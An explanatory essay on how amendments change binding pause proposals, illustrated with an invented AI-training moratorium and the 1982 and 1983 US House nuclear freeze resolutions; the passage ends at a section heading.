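# Freeze and moratorium resolutions: how amendments change binding pause proposals, and how long pauses last

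## What a freeze or moratorium proposal contains and how it gets amended

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) traces the word to Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment that the emperor granted by edict. Over time it came to cover the suspension of any activity. A freeze holds an activity or a stock at its present level. In arms control, a freeze stops the testing, production and deployment of weapons but leaves existing arsenals in place. Governments and scientists have used or debated such halts for nuclear weapons, whaling and genetic research, and proposals to pause the training of the most capable AI models have the same basic structure. Other members can change almost every part of a proposal between the sponsor's first draft and the adopted text,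 and changing a few words can determine whether it stops anything.

A moratorium stops an activity for a time, after which the authorities may forbid it for good, let it resume, or let it resume under controls. A ban has no built-in end, while regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. In practice, the terms overlap. Herzog and Parson found that the ETC Group, a campaign organisation opposed to large-scale climate modification, used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably, with an end condition so strict that its moratorium was close to a ban.

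Freezes and moratoria can also overlap, as they do in Antarctica. In 1948 Chile proposed freezing all territorial claims on the continent, and all objections to them, for five to ten years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 refined this idea by letting states keep their existing claims but barring new or larger ones while the treaty is in force. The arrangement is a freeze because claims stay at their 1959 level, and a moratorium because the prohibition lasts only as long as the treaty.

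### Scope, actors and termination conditions

Herzog and Parson describe any moratorium by three basic characteristics: its scope, who adopts it and whom it binds, and the conditions that end it.

A proposal's scope is the set of activities that must stop. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the intentional modification of the global climate to offset warming. All eighteen would suspend large-scale deployment. The strictest would also stop even the smallest field experiments, and some are vague enough that they could cover computer modelling. Several distinguish activities by purpose, allowing research but not work towards an operational capability, and give little guidance on how to tell the two apart.

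The people who call for a pause may also be the ones who observe it, as when scientists agree to suspend their own experiments. Such a group usually has only persuasion to hold its members to the pause, while a government that imposes a halt on others can use law or money.

A termination condition is the date, event or decision rule that ends the moratorium. Herzog and Parson's examples are ten years, a rise in global temperature above 2.5 degrees, and a majority vote at an annual meeting. Texts often combine these conditions. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty parties adopted a fifty-year moratorium on mining, after which they may hold a review conference. At the urging of the United States, they added an exit clause. If a party proposes a mining regime that fails to enter into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining two years later.

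Herzog and Parson also sort moratoria by purpose:

- A risk-management moratorium gives time to study and control a danger, as when biologists paused certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different sources.
- A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity wrong in itself, as with the de facto moratorium on fetal research.
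- A bargaining moratorium stops provocative acts while parties negotiate, as when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests in 1958 at the start of test-ban talks.

A moratorium's purpose affects who supports it. People engaged in a risky activity sometimes back a moratorium meant to manage the risk, if only to avoid harsher rules from outside. Herzog and Parson conjecture that these people never back a moratorium based on principle. People support many moratoriums for mixed reasons. The whaling moratorium, for example, drew support both from people worried about extinction and from people who thought killing whales was wrong.

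The evidence behind this framework comes from Herzog and Parson's study of twelve moratoria, all of which took effect, formally or in practice. They deliberately left out mere proposals, such as the campaign for a worldwide moratorium on the death penalty. Their cases can therefore show how adopted pauses differ, but not how often proposals fail or how often amendments turn a proposed pause into something else. Recorded votes and successive drafts are better evidence on those points.

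### What legal force a text can have

The same halt can appear in documents of very different legal weight.

| Form | Who must agree | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bill or joint resolution of the US Congress | House, Senate and President, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Becomes law |
| Concurrent resolution | House and Senate | Expresses an opinion or manages Congress's own business |
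| Simple resolution | One house | The same, for that house alone |
| Sense-of-Congress clause | Whoever must approve the measure that contains it | None, even inside an enacted law |
| Funding rider | Congress and the President, as part of a spending law | Forbids the use of the money for a named activity |
| Treaty | The states that join; for the United States, the President with two-thirds of the Senate | Binds the states that join |
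| Decision by a treaty's parties | The parties, under the treaty's own rules | Binding or advisory, depending on the treaty and the decision |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Member states, by vote | In general a recommendation to states |

A resolution's form sets only an upper limit on how binding it can be. A joint resolution can pass both houses, be signed by the President and still only urge him to open talks. Much depends on the verb. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for House members, reserves "shall" for requirements and "may not" for prohibitions in its *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). Killion (2022) warns congressional staff in *Understanding Federal Legislation* that a prohibition might not reduce the prohibited conduct without a way to enforce it.

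A sense-of-Congress clause is the mildest of these instruments. Congressman Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) proposed that Congress declare that the government "should work with" frontier AI companies on research to control, among other things, the ability of AI systems to replicate themselves. Enacting it would have imposed no duty on any company or agency. Sponsors still have a reason to seek such clauses because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016), foreign governments read them as evidence of shifts in US policy, and federal agencies watch them as an early sign that Congress may change the law.

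A funding rider bars agencies and recipients from using the money for the named purpose, but leaves a company free to spend its own. House and Senate rules discourage policy-making in spending bills, and drafters get around them by wording riders as prohibitions. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023) gives an example from a bill for the 1910 fiscal year. The chair rejected an amendment requiring that material "shall be of American manufacture", then allowed a version that barred spending on anything else. The rules also discourage riders that make funding depend on a future event. In the House, however, a member has to raise the objection, and the House has for decades waived most such objections in advance. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* reports that the executive branch sometimes treats an enacted rider as not binding, on the ground that Congress exceeded its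 legislative power.

International texts also vary in legal force. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision on climate engineering. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, which governs dumping at sea, adopted a binding amendment against marine geoengineering, but neither the United States nor Russia belonged to the Protocol. Herzog and Parson describe a 1989 UN General Assembly vote to support making Antarctica a "world park" free of mining. The pending mining treaty failed not because of this vote but because it could not enter into force without Australia and France, which refused to ratify it.

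### How a text changes on its way through Congress

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which may send it back to the full House unchanged, with amendments, or with an entirely different text (Davis and Rybicki 2023, *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives*). A perfecting amendment changes only part of the text. A substitute amendment replaces the whole operative text, and House practice calls this an "amendment in the nature of a substitute".

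The order of votes gives amendments an advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments in the House* (2015) explains that members vote on changes to an amendment before they vote on the amendment itself. When a committee proposes a substitute, the House usually treats it as the original bill, so members who support the sponsor's first draft may never get to vote for it.

Some amendments add a rule of construction, a clause providing that nothing in the text shall be read to prevent some named activity. Such a clause is worded as a clarification but is often an exemption in effect. Killion describes a closely related device, the savings clause, which can exempt existing organisations or conduct from a new law permanently, temporarily or on conditions. The reach of such clauses is not always predictable. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court split five to four over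 whether a savings clause in the Federal Arbitration Act let courts refuse to enforce agreements that barred employees from bringing class actions.

Opponents can also use a motion to table, which, if successful, disposes of a measure or an amendment without a direct vote on its merits. Delay can also defeat a bill, because a bill that has not passed dies when the two-year Congress ends. Treaties, however, can remain before the Senate indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025).

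When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they must approve identical text before it can go to the President. They can send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to settle on a common text (Rybicki 2021, *Conference Committee and Related Procedures*). A pause that survives every vote in the House can still be cut back at this stage.

### Five amendments to an invented pause

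The following text is invented for illustration, and so are all the amendments to it:

> For three years from the date of enactment, no person may train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The figure, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is a compute threshold, and the rule applies to models trained with more computing than that. From the day Congress adopts the text until a set date, it forbids everyone within US jurisdiction from training above the threshold. A real bill would also name an enforcing agency and a penalty.

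An amendment can change the order of steps so that the sentence reads: "The President shall open talks with other governments on limits to AI training, and for three years from the conclusion of those talks no person may train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations." This keeps the threshold and the three-year length, but the text forbids no training on the day it is adopted. It only requires the President to open talks, and nobody has to finish them, so the halt might never start. A deadline for the talks would restore much of the original, because the halt would then start on a known date whether or not the governments had agreed.

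An amendment can weaken the proposal's legal force by beginning the sentence with "It is the sense of Congress that" and changing "may not" to "should not". The amended text forbids nothing, either at adoption or later. A sponsor who could not keep the full prohibition might instead try for a funding rider, which bars the use of money in a spending law for training above the threshold. The rider would bind federal agencies and recipients of the money from the start, but a company using its own capital could continue such training.

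An amendment can exempt activities from the pause by adding a sentence after the original: "Nothing in this Act shall be construed to prohibit training for national defense or for the improvement of a model already in use." The pause still begins at once, and companies may not train a wholly new commercial model above the threshold. How much else it stops depends on what counts as an improvement. If a company can describe its next model as a new version of the last one, the exemption may free the firms the sponsor meant to restrict.

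An amendment can shorten the time limit, for example from three years to ninety days. This is the only amendment that leaves the pause unchanged on its first day, and everything the original text forbade stays forbidden until the ninety-first. A company whose next large run was due in six months would not have to change its plans. The shorter limit also shifts the burden of action to supporters of a longer pause. The law ends without a vote at its sunset, the date on which it lapses unless renewed, so they must get a new text through both houses and past the President.

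An amendment can make the pause depend on other countries by adding a clause under which the Act takes effect only when the President certifies that every other country with such training has adopted a comparable prohibition. The Act then forbids nothing on the day it is adopted, and foreign legislatures control whether it ever will. Real bills contain such clauses. Killion quotes a 2009 nuclear disarmament bill that would have taken effect only once the President certified that all other nuclear-armed countries had comparable legal requirements in force. If the clause instead ended the pause when another country trained a model above the threshold, the full prohibition would apply from the first day until that happened.

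### Why sponsors accept amendments

The simplest reason sponsors accept weakening amendments is that they need the votes. If all 435 members of the House vote, a bill needs 218. Suppose 150 members want a hypothetical pause as drafted, 40 would vote for it only with a defence exemption, and 28 only with a shorter time limit. The sponsor can reach 218 only by conceding both points, and the result is weaker than either group asked for. Concessions add up because reluctant members often have different objections. If the President vetoes the bill, an override needs a two-thirds majority, which is 290 votes in a full House. Treaty negotiations can be harder still when every party must ratify, because one government can then block the whole text.

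Herzog and Parson see the same pressure in their cases. People who think an activity is wrong in itself would prefer a ban, but they settle for a moratorium to win over allies who worry only about risk. Those allies usually want research or risk assessment to continue, so the moratorium's scope narrows. Only one of the twelve cases, fetal research, was a conflict purely over principle.

A weaker text can also be worth having. Environmental groups wanted a complete ban on Antarctic mining but counted the 1991 moratorium as a victory despite its exit clause. Herzog and Parson argue that a stronger version might not have survived the discovery of a valuable deposit. Sponsors may hope to tighten the terms later, as happened when opponents of dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea eventually turned a moratorium into a full prohibition. Both examples come from a sample of pauses that took effect,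 which excludes cases where sponsors conceded so much that nothing stopped.

Concessions can also lose votes, because some of the 150 may refuse to support a text that no longer forbids anything on the first day. Members who don't intend to vote for the pause can still vote for the amendments that weaken it.

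## Changing the order of steps in the 1982 nuclear freeze resolution

In August 1982 the US House of Representatives reversed the order of the two steps in a resolution for a Soviet-American nuclear freeze. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had proposed that the two countries freeze their arsenals and then reduce them. The House voted for reductions first and a freeze afterwards, and kept the word "freeze" in the resolution.

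The Senate had adopted a forerunner in 1970, a non-binding resolution urging both superpowers to suspend strategic weapons systems while they negotiated the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I). Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that each country could fire at the other's territory. Senator Edward Brooke's original draft covered only flight tests of missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets. The Foreign Relations Committee widened it to all strategic systems, offensive and defensive. The United States still began deploying multiple-warhead missiles that year. By 1982 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 320 submarine-launched Poseidon missiles with nine or ten each, according to *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982). The Soviet Union had also deployed several types of multiple-warhead missile.

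### From a unilateral moratorium to a bilateral freeze

Randall Forsberg, who directed a small research institute in Massachusetts, revived the idea in 1979, when peace groups were asking the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She published her proposal in April 1980 as the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", and explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that it "had to be simple, effective and bilateral". The movement therefore made the first concession before any legislator saw the text, because a bilateral freeze, unlike a unilateral moratorium, could start only with Moscow's consent.

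The "Call" asked the two countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the halt had to cover all three activities because a complete freeze would be easier to verify. She would still have let some facilities operate under special safeguards to deal with ageing weapons.

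The "Call" attracted little notice until November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze. New England town meetings and city councils followed, and the Congressional Record lists freeze resolutions sent to the Senate from places as small as Rockland, Maine, and New Philadelphia, Ohio. By the end of 1982, seven state legislatures had passed freeze resolutions, according to *Nuclear Freeze*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982). In November 1982 the freeze was on 28 state or local ballots and won on 25.

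These votes could not stop a weapon either. In California, for example, voters authorised their governor to write to the President and other federal officials, urging them to propose an immediate nuclear freeze to the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a conservative critique, attributed the results partly to the simple yes-or-no choice, which many voters used to express a general hope. That may be so, but the results still made it politically risky for a member of Congress to be seen opposing a freeze.

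### Freeze first or reduce first

Senators Edward Kennedy (Democrat) and Mark Hatfield (Republican) introduced their freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. Twenty days later, Henry Jackson (Democrat) and John Warner (Republican) introduced a rival resolution that the White House had helped to draft. President Reagan endorsed it the next day. Time magazine counted 61 Senate sponsors for Jackson-Warner and 20 for Kennedy-Hatfield. Over the following months, Congress produced three more texts.

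| Text | Stage in 1982 | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy-Hatfield (S.J.Res. 163) | Introduced 10 March | Freeze on testing, production and further deployment | Major reductions |
| Jackson-Warner (S.J.Res. 177) | Introduced 30 March | Reductions to equal, much lower levels | Freeze at those levels |
| S.J.Res. 212 | Senate committee, 12–5, 9 June | Reductions to equal levels | None; no mention of a freeze |
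| H.J.Res. 521 as reported | House committee, 28–8, 23 June | Freeze, pursued through arms talks | Substantial reductions |
| Broomfield substitute to H.J.Res. 521 | House floor, 204–202, 5 August | Reductions to equal, much lower levels | Freeze at those levels |

Lowenthal and Freedman observed that once Reagan had endorsed a text that included a freeze, the debate was more about when to freeze than whether to do so.

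Under Jackson-Warner, both countries could go on building until they had agreed on reductions and carried them out. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which opened on 29 June 1982, Reagan proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads from about 7,500 to 5,000 over five to ten years. Even if the negotiators had signed a treaty that day, the cuts would not have been finished until some time between 1987 and 1992. The Pentagon planned to deploy the MX, a new land-based missile, in 1986, before the earliest of those dates. The Trident II submarine missile was due in 1989. The two governments did not sign a START treaty until 1991.

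The reduce-first order also allowed the United States to deploy the Pershing II and cruise missiles it planned to put in Western Europe. Jackson saw this as an advantage: "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked." But the order also allowed the Soviet Union to keep building, which critics said would make reductions harder to reach.

A freeze at existing levels would have suspended much of Reagan's programme of new bombers, missiles and submarines. Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that it would affect at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion requested for strategic forces in the 1983 fiscal year. Passing Kennedy-Hatfield would not have suspended anything immediately, because its operative clause said that the two countries should "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze". Reporters and opponents called this an immediate freeze, but the freeze was only an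 immediate objective and depended on an agreement with Moscow.

Some sponsors read their own text loosely, treating Forsberg's halt as a subject for negotiation even before the White House rewrote it. In the Congressional Record (1982), Senator John Chafee, a Republican cosponsor, supported the freeze as a subject for negotiation and said it should not cast doubt on modernising American forces where Soviet developments made that necessary. Alan Cranston, a Democrat who backed the California ballot measure, left it to negotiators to decide whether newer weapons could replace ageing ones.

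The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a different starting point in May. He was prepared to agree to freeze the number of strategic weapons as soon as the START talks began, and to limit their modernisation. The talks opened without such an agreement, and the Soviet government kept asking for a freeze during them.

### The argument about parity

A freeze would preserve any lead one side already had, so much of the dispute over the order of steps was about whether the Soviet Union was ahead.

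Supporters of Kennedy-Hatfield thought the two sides were at rough parity. George Mitchell, a Democratic senator from Maine, had refused to back earlier freeze resolutions because none met his three conditions: a freeze had to be mutual and verifiable, and it could not lock the United States into inferiority. He decided that Kennedy-Hatfield met all three. Cranston argued that the arsenals were so large that small imbalances hardly mattered. He said that two American submarines could destroy all 240 Soviet cities with more than 100,000 people, and that fifteen were on patrol at any time.

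Reagan said at a press conference on 31 March that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority". In his view, a freeze would preserve that lead and leave Moscow with little reason to bargain. The next day a State Department official, Richard Burt, recast the claim as a worry about trends. In support of the President, the Heritage Foundation counted three American and at least nineteen Soviet strategic missiles that were new or significantly upgraded since 1971. These figures count types and versions, so they don't show how many missiles or warheads each side had.

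On other measures, Lowenthal and Freedman found the United States ahead in total warheads and in the accuracy of its land-based missiles. The Soviet Union led in launchers, total explosive power and throw-weight, the payload its missiles could carry. Soviet land-based missiles had more than four times the throw-weight of American ones, about 9.95 million pounds against 2.22 million. Soviet forces were also newer, so a long freeze would have left the United States with the older weapons. Lowenthal and Freedman concluded that American vulnerability had no definitive answer and was partly a matter of perception.

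The reduce-first side had the stronger case on throw-weight and age, but that doesn't show that building more weapons would lead to reductions. Kennedy mocked the idea as "voodoo arms control, which says you must have more in order to have less." Mitchell argued that no agreement was possible if Washington insisted on superiority first, because Moscow would not accept inferiority either. His objection applies better to the administration's military build-up than to Jackson-Warner, which called for equal levels.

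Verification was also a problem whichever step came first. Earlier agreements had limited launchers because satellites could count them. A freeze on production would have required checks on factories, perhaps including inspections of a kind the Soviet Union had often resisted, so a freeze-first agreement might have taken years too. As for reductions, Lowenthal pointed out that the smaller the permitted forces, the fewer hidden weapons it would take to upset the balance.

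### The committee texts

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee avoided the dispute by dropping the freeze. S.J.Res. 212 commended Reagan's START proposal and called for sharp reductions to equal levels. It also called on the United States not to undercut SALT I or SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the Senate had never approved. Conservatives objected to this clause. A letter to Reagan in the files of the Reagan Library called the resolution "de facto" ratification of SALT II and urged him to withdraw his administration's support. In September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee concluded that S.J.Res. 212 was an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power and recommended that the Senate reject it. Lowenthal and Freedman list no floor vote on it by early December.

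The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the freeze and put it first. H.J.Res. 521, sponsored by Clement Zablocki and Jonathan Bingham, used the "when and how" language of Kennedy-Hatfield and made the freeze an objective of the START talks. It also called for the United States to promptly approve SALT II if verification was adequate, and it incorporated the separate talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe into START.

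Each addition gave opponents something else to criticize. The Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982) objected that Moscow could meet SALT II's cuts by scrapping its oldest weapons, and that merging the two sets of talks would make agreement less likely. In his *Letter to the Speaker and Members of the House of Representatives* (1982), Reagan warned that the committee's text would signal that the United States was willing to accept a freeze with "dangerous asymmetries" and return to a flawed treaty. He asked members to vote instead for a substitute by William Broomfield, William Carney and Samuel Stratton.

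### The House votes of 5 August

Broomfield offered this text on the floor as a substitute amendment. Before the House voted on it, members added an amendment by Benjamin Gilman expressing the sense of Congress that a continued arms race was unacceptable and that START deserved the highest priority. It made the substitute sound more urgent but did not limit any weapons.

The House adopted the substitute by 204 to 202. If one supporter had switched sides, the substitute would have failed on a 203–203 tie. Opponents then tried to send the resolution back to committee and lost, 175 to 229. The House passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125.

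Final passage received 273 votes, 69 more than the substitute. Because 406 of the House's 435 members voted on the substitute, at most 29 of the additional votes could have come from members who missed that vote. At least 40 members must therefore have voted against reversing the order and then for the reversed text. Some may have thought a call for arms reductions was better than nothing, and voting yes also let them tell constituents that they had voted for a freeze.

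They could say so because of the wording that survived. According to the summary in Voteview's database of congressional votes (*97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982), Congress urges the Soviet Union in the passed measure to conclude an agreement that "freezes strategic nuclear forces at equal and substantially reduced levels". The database still lists the measure under its original title, which calls for a freeze and for approval of SALT II, but the summary does not mention that approval. The passed version also limited the freeze to strategic forces, whereas H.J.Res. 521 would have frozen nuclear warheads and delivery systems generally.

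A freeze "at reduced levels" could not begin until both sides had reached those levels. Under the Broomfield text, which the House adopted, the two governments first had to agree on what counted as equal, then on how to verify it, and then destroy enough weapons to reach the reduced levels. The text set no deadline and did not require either side to stop adding weapons in the meantime, so the freeze might never have started. The committee's version also needed Soviet agreement and would not have stopped anything on the day it passed, but the first agreement under it would have halted production and deployment. Under the Broomfield text, the first agreement would have started reductions, and new weapons could still have entered service until those reductions were finished.

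People on both sides treated the 204–202 vote as decisive. Reagan congratulated the House in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982) and thanked the substitute's three authors. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that the House had rejected the freeze. In the autumn campaign, Peace PAC, a political action committee, gave money to the opponents of twelve House members it called the "Doomsday Dozen". Its director told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* that the main charge against them was their August vote against the freeze. Nine months after the substitute passed, a newly elected House approved a freeze-first resolution by 278 to 149, but only after amending it (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, 1983).

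## Conditions and exemptions added to the 1983 nuclear freeze resolution

H.J.Res. 13, the freeze resolution the House took up in March 1983, put the freeze back ahead of reductions. Opponents never reversed that order again, but they won an amendment under which a freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow. The text the House passed on 4 May also exempted a long list of weapons and activities from the freeze.

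The House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Wisconsin Democrat Clement Zablocki, approved the resolution by 27 to 9, with support from four Republicans and all but one of the committee's Democrats, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. The committee endorsed a "mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, production and further deployment" of nuclear weapons. Time warned that victory on the floor would be "somewhat deceptive" because the resolution differed from the one the House had defeated before. One difference concerned SALT II. The committee had endorsed the treaty in 1982, but the version that passed in 1983 only called for the START talks to preserve existing limits on nuclear weapons, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

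Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, said in a floor speech on 15 March that thirteen state legislatures and 125 city councils supported the freeze. He urged members to adopt the committee's text without "weakening amendments", arguing that a freeze meant stopping with "no ifs, ands, ors, or buts", and reprinted the speech in his *Weekly Report*. The version that passed seven weeks later had four rules of construction.

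### Defeated amendments and seven weeks of delay

In the first round of debate, opponents proposed an amendment that would have let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own proposal for reductions. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that the House rejected it by 215 to 209. It would have passed if four members had changed sides. Reagan could then have complied by continuing the START talks as before, so the resolution would still have included a freeze but given him no reason to seek one.

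Samuel Stratton, a New York Democrat who had co-written the 1982 substitute, then proposed to exempt Reagan's build-up, including the MX missile and the B-1 bomber, from the freeze. He argued that without the exemption a freeze would cripple the American deterrent within a few years. Supporters of the freeze replied that the two sides' forces were already equal and that the build-up would turn into a threat of aggression. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Reagan's supporters that it was fine if they wanted to build the MX and other first-strike weapons, but "We don't want to build them."

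The House defeated Stratton's amendment by 226 to 195, a wider margin than on the choice amendment. Stratton's amendment would have damaged the freeze more, because the United States could have kept adding new missiles and bombers after a freeze agreement took effect, while the Soviet Union stopped. Moscow would have had little reason to sign unless its own new weapons were exempt too, and then the freeze would have stopped very little on either side.

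Sponsors had expected to pass the resolution that week, but amendments and delaying tactics slowed the House, and its leaders postponed the final vote. On 21 March someone wrote to congratulate Leonard Holihan, the chairman of the Counter Freeze Committee, on his role in stopping the freeze movement "in its tracks" (Reagan Library, 1983). The congratulations were premature, but the delay gave opponents more time to offer amendments and to question sponsors about what the resolution would do.

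On 21 April Zablocki moved to limit debate, and the House agreed by 214 to 194. The motion eliminated about 40 pending amendments to a central part of the resolution, according to the Associated Press report *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1983). All 214 votes in favor came from Democrats, and 34 Democrats joined 160 Republicans in voting against it. Opponents accused the Democratic leadership of turning the resolution into a vote of no confidence in Reagan's arms policy. The Speaker, Thomas P. O'Neill, insisted that it was a matter of conscience and predicted that the freeze would eventually pass by 50 to 100 votes, but he then postponed the final vote again.

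The long debate also exposed a gap in the resolution's text. After more than 30 hours, the Washington office of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign wrote to House members that the question of how a bilateral freeze would relate to reductions had become prominent. Opponents were about to win their most important change on this point. The letter is also in the files of the Reagan Library.

### The Levitas amendment

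The committee's text called for a freeze followed by reductions, but did not make the freeze depend on the reductions. The freeze would continue even if the two governments then failed to agree on cuts. Reagan had long complained that Moscow would have little reason to bargain once it had a freeze.

Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed an amendment requiring the arms reductions "to be achieved within a reasonable specified period of time", with negotiators deciding how long that was. The House adopted it by 221 to 203 shortly before the final vote, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. If nine supporters had voted against it, the amendment would have failed on a tie. Republicans held fewer than 170 seats, so more than 50 Democrats must have voted for it.

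The quoted words set a deadline for reductions but do not mention ending a freeze. However, supporters of the freeze and Reagan's supporters agreed that the freeze would be void if the two governments missed the deadline. On that reading, the freeze was provisional. The governments would agree to a freeze and set a period for reductions, during which both would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. If they had not achieved the reductions by the end of that period, both could start again.

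Suppose a freeze had taken effect at the start of 1985, with three years allowed for reductions. The United States could not have deployed the MX missile in 1986 as planned. If the two sides had not made their cuts by the start of 1988, it could have deployed the missile then, about two years late. Under the committee's text, it could not have deployed the MX for as long as the freeze agreement lasted, whether or not the reduction talks succeeded.

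How long the freeze could last therefore depended largely on the deadline for reductions, which the House left to the negotiators. Reagan's own START proposal spread its warhead cuts over five to ten years, and a freeze with a ten-year deadline would have lasted well into the 1990s. The two sides would almost certainly have missed a one-year deadline. The reductions also had to be "achieved" by the deadline, so on a strict reading the freeze would have ended even if the two sides had signed a treaty on reductions but not finished dismantling the weapons in time.

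The amendment was a reasonable answer to Reagan's complaint about incentives. If the Soviet Union valued the freeze, because it was ahead or because it feared the next generation of American weapons, it would have to accept cuts to keep it. That pressure would not work on a government that wanted the freeze to end, which could let the reduction talks fail instead of formally withdrawing. Since the Reagan administration opposed a freeze and had new missiles on the way, the clause would have given it a way to end the freeze as well as a bargaining tool.

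Supporters of a moratorium with an expiry date can at least prepare for a vote to renew it. Under the Levitas amendment, however, the negotiators would choose the deadline, and either government could end the freeze by preventing the reductions needed to continue it. The exit clause in the 1991 Antarctic mining moratorium is similar.

Opponents called the amendment a major step away from the straightforward freeze the sponsors had first advocated. Sponsors said it had at least kept the central principle of a freeze. The sponsors were right about the order of steps, because both sides would have stopped adding new weapons at the first agreement under the Levitas amendment, whereas the Broomfield substitute of 1982 would have let them continue until they finished their reductions. But the opponents had won a great deal on duration. The halt would originally have lasted until both governments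 agreed to end it, but under the amendment either could let it expire.

### Weapons left free until a treaty

Some exemptions in the final text limited the freeze in the years before any agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, while others would have shaped the agreement itself. Voteview's summary of the text as passed does not separate the committee's clauses from those added on the floor, so the exemptions cannot all be credited to the freeze's opponents.

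The broadest exemption covered modernization. Until both countries had ratified the resolution's arms control objectives, nothing in it would prevent the United States from modernizing and deploying weapons to maintain its nuclear deterrent. This left Reagan's whole strategic programme free to continue until ratification, including the MX and B-1. In March the House had rejected Stratton's proposal to exempt those two weapons from the freeze itself, which would have protected them after ratification too.

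A treaty may be ratified long after negotiators finish it, or never, as happened with SALT II. If a freeze treaty had also gone unratified, the modernization exemption would have remained in force even though both governments had signed.

A separate clause protected the deployment of American missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO had decided to station cruise and Pershing II missiles there unless Moscow substantially reduced its own similar missiles, and the first American missiles were due later in 1983. The House stated that, without a bilateral agreement, the resolution was not intended to prevent the United States from meeting its responsibilities under that decision. The clause also dealt with Senator Jackson's 1982 objection that freezing first would leave Western Europe "naked", but only until an agreement was reached. If a freeze had taken effect halfway through the deployment, the remaining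 missiles would have needed their own exemption.

The House also exempted dual-capable delivery systems, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The United States could modernize these systems and deploy new ones as its defence posture required. The exemption applied only during negotiations, so the negotiators would have to decide how a freeze would treat these systems. Many fighter-bombers are dual-capable, and without the exemption a freeze on "other delivery systems" might have been read as covering aircraft that the armed forces wanted mainly for conventional war. Forsberg's "Call" had avoided much of this problem by leaving such aircraft out.

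Like Kennedy-Hatfield in 1982, H.J.Res. 13 called on the two countries to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. It would not have stopped any weapon before they agreed, so these clauses exempted nothing it would otherwise have stopped. They still mattered politically, because Congress votes on money for new weapons every year, and a member who had voted for a freeze in May could expect opponents of the MX to bring it up in the next spending debate. The modernization clause gave that member an answer. It also made the resolution less useful to the freeze movement, which wanted to stop the new missiles and could no longer cite the House vote as a judgement against them.

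### Exemptions from the freeze itself

The exemption for submarines would have continued under an agreement, which was to freeze warheads, missiles and other delivery systems, "excluding submarines". On the most natural reading, both countries could have kept building missile submarines but not new missiles to put in them. A new submarine would have had to take its missiles from an older one or from existing stocks. Both navies could therefore have replaced ageing submarines without adding to the number of missiles, though the newer submarines might have been quieter and harder to find.

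The House also provided that a freeze agreement would not prohibit one-for-one replacement of nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles with new ones of the same type. This dealt with a problem Forsberg had recognised, that warheads and missiles deteriorate during any long freeze.

The replacement clause would have allowed more or less depending on the meaning of "type." If it meant the same model, the United States could have replaced a worn-out Minuteman III only with another Minuteman III. If it meant the same broad class, such as land-based ballistic missiles, the far more powerful MX might have qualified. The clause would also have made a freeze harder to verify than the complete halt Forsberg wanted, because factories could have stayed open and inspectors would have had to confirm that each new weapon matched one that had left service.

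The resolution also exempted safety-related improvements to strategic bombers. The clause had no end date, but it covered only how to interpret the resolution itself, so negotiators might still have needed to write the exemption into a treaty. Repairs to a bomber's wings or fuel system would clearly qualify as safety work. Equipment that helped the crew evade Soviet air defences would be harder to classify, because it would both protect the crew and make the bomber a more effective weapon.

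The House also stated that a freeze agreement should leave the United States free to take steps involving strategic systems if they would protect American lives, an exemption that could have become very large. On 23 March, a week into the debate, Reagan had proposed research into a defence against ballistic missiles. Such a defence could be presented as protecting lives, but it could also weaken the other side's deterrent, and that side would then want more missiles to get through it. The resolution raised this problem elsewhere by directing the talks to discuss the impact of comprehensive defence systems consistent with an existing treaty.

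### Conditions on an agreement

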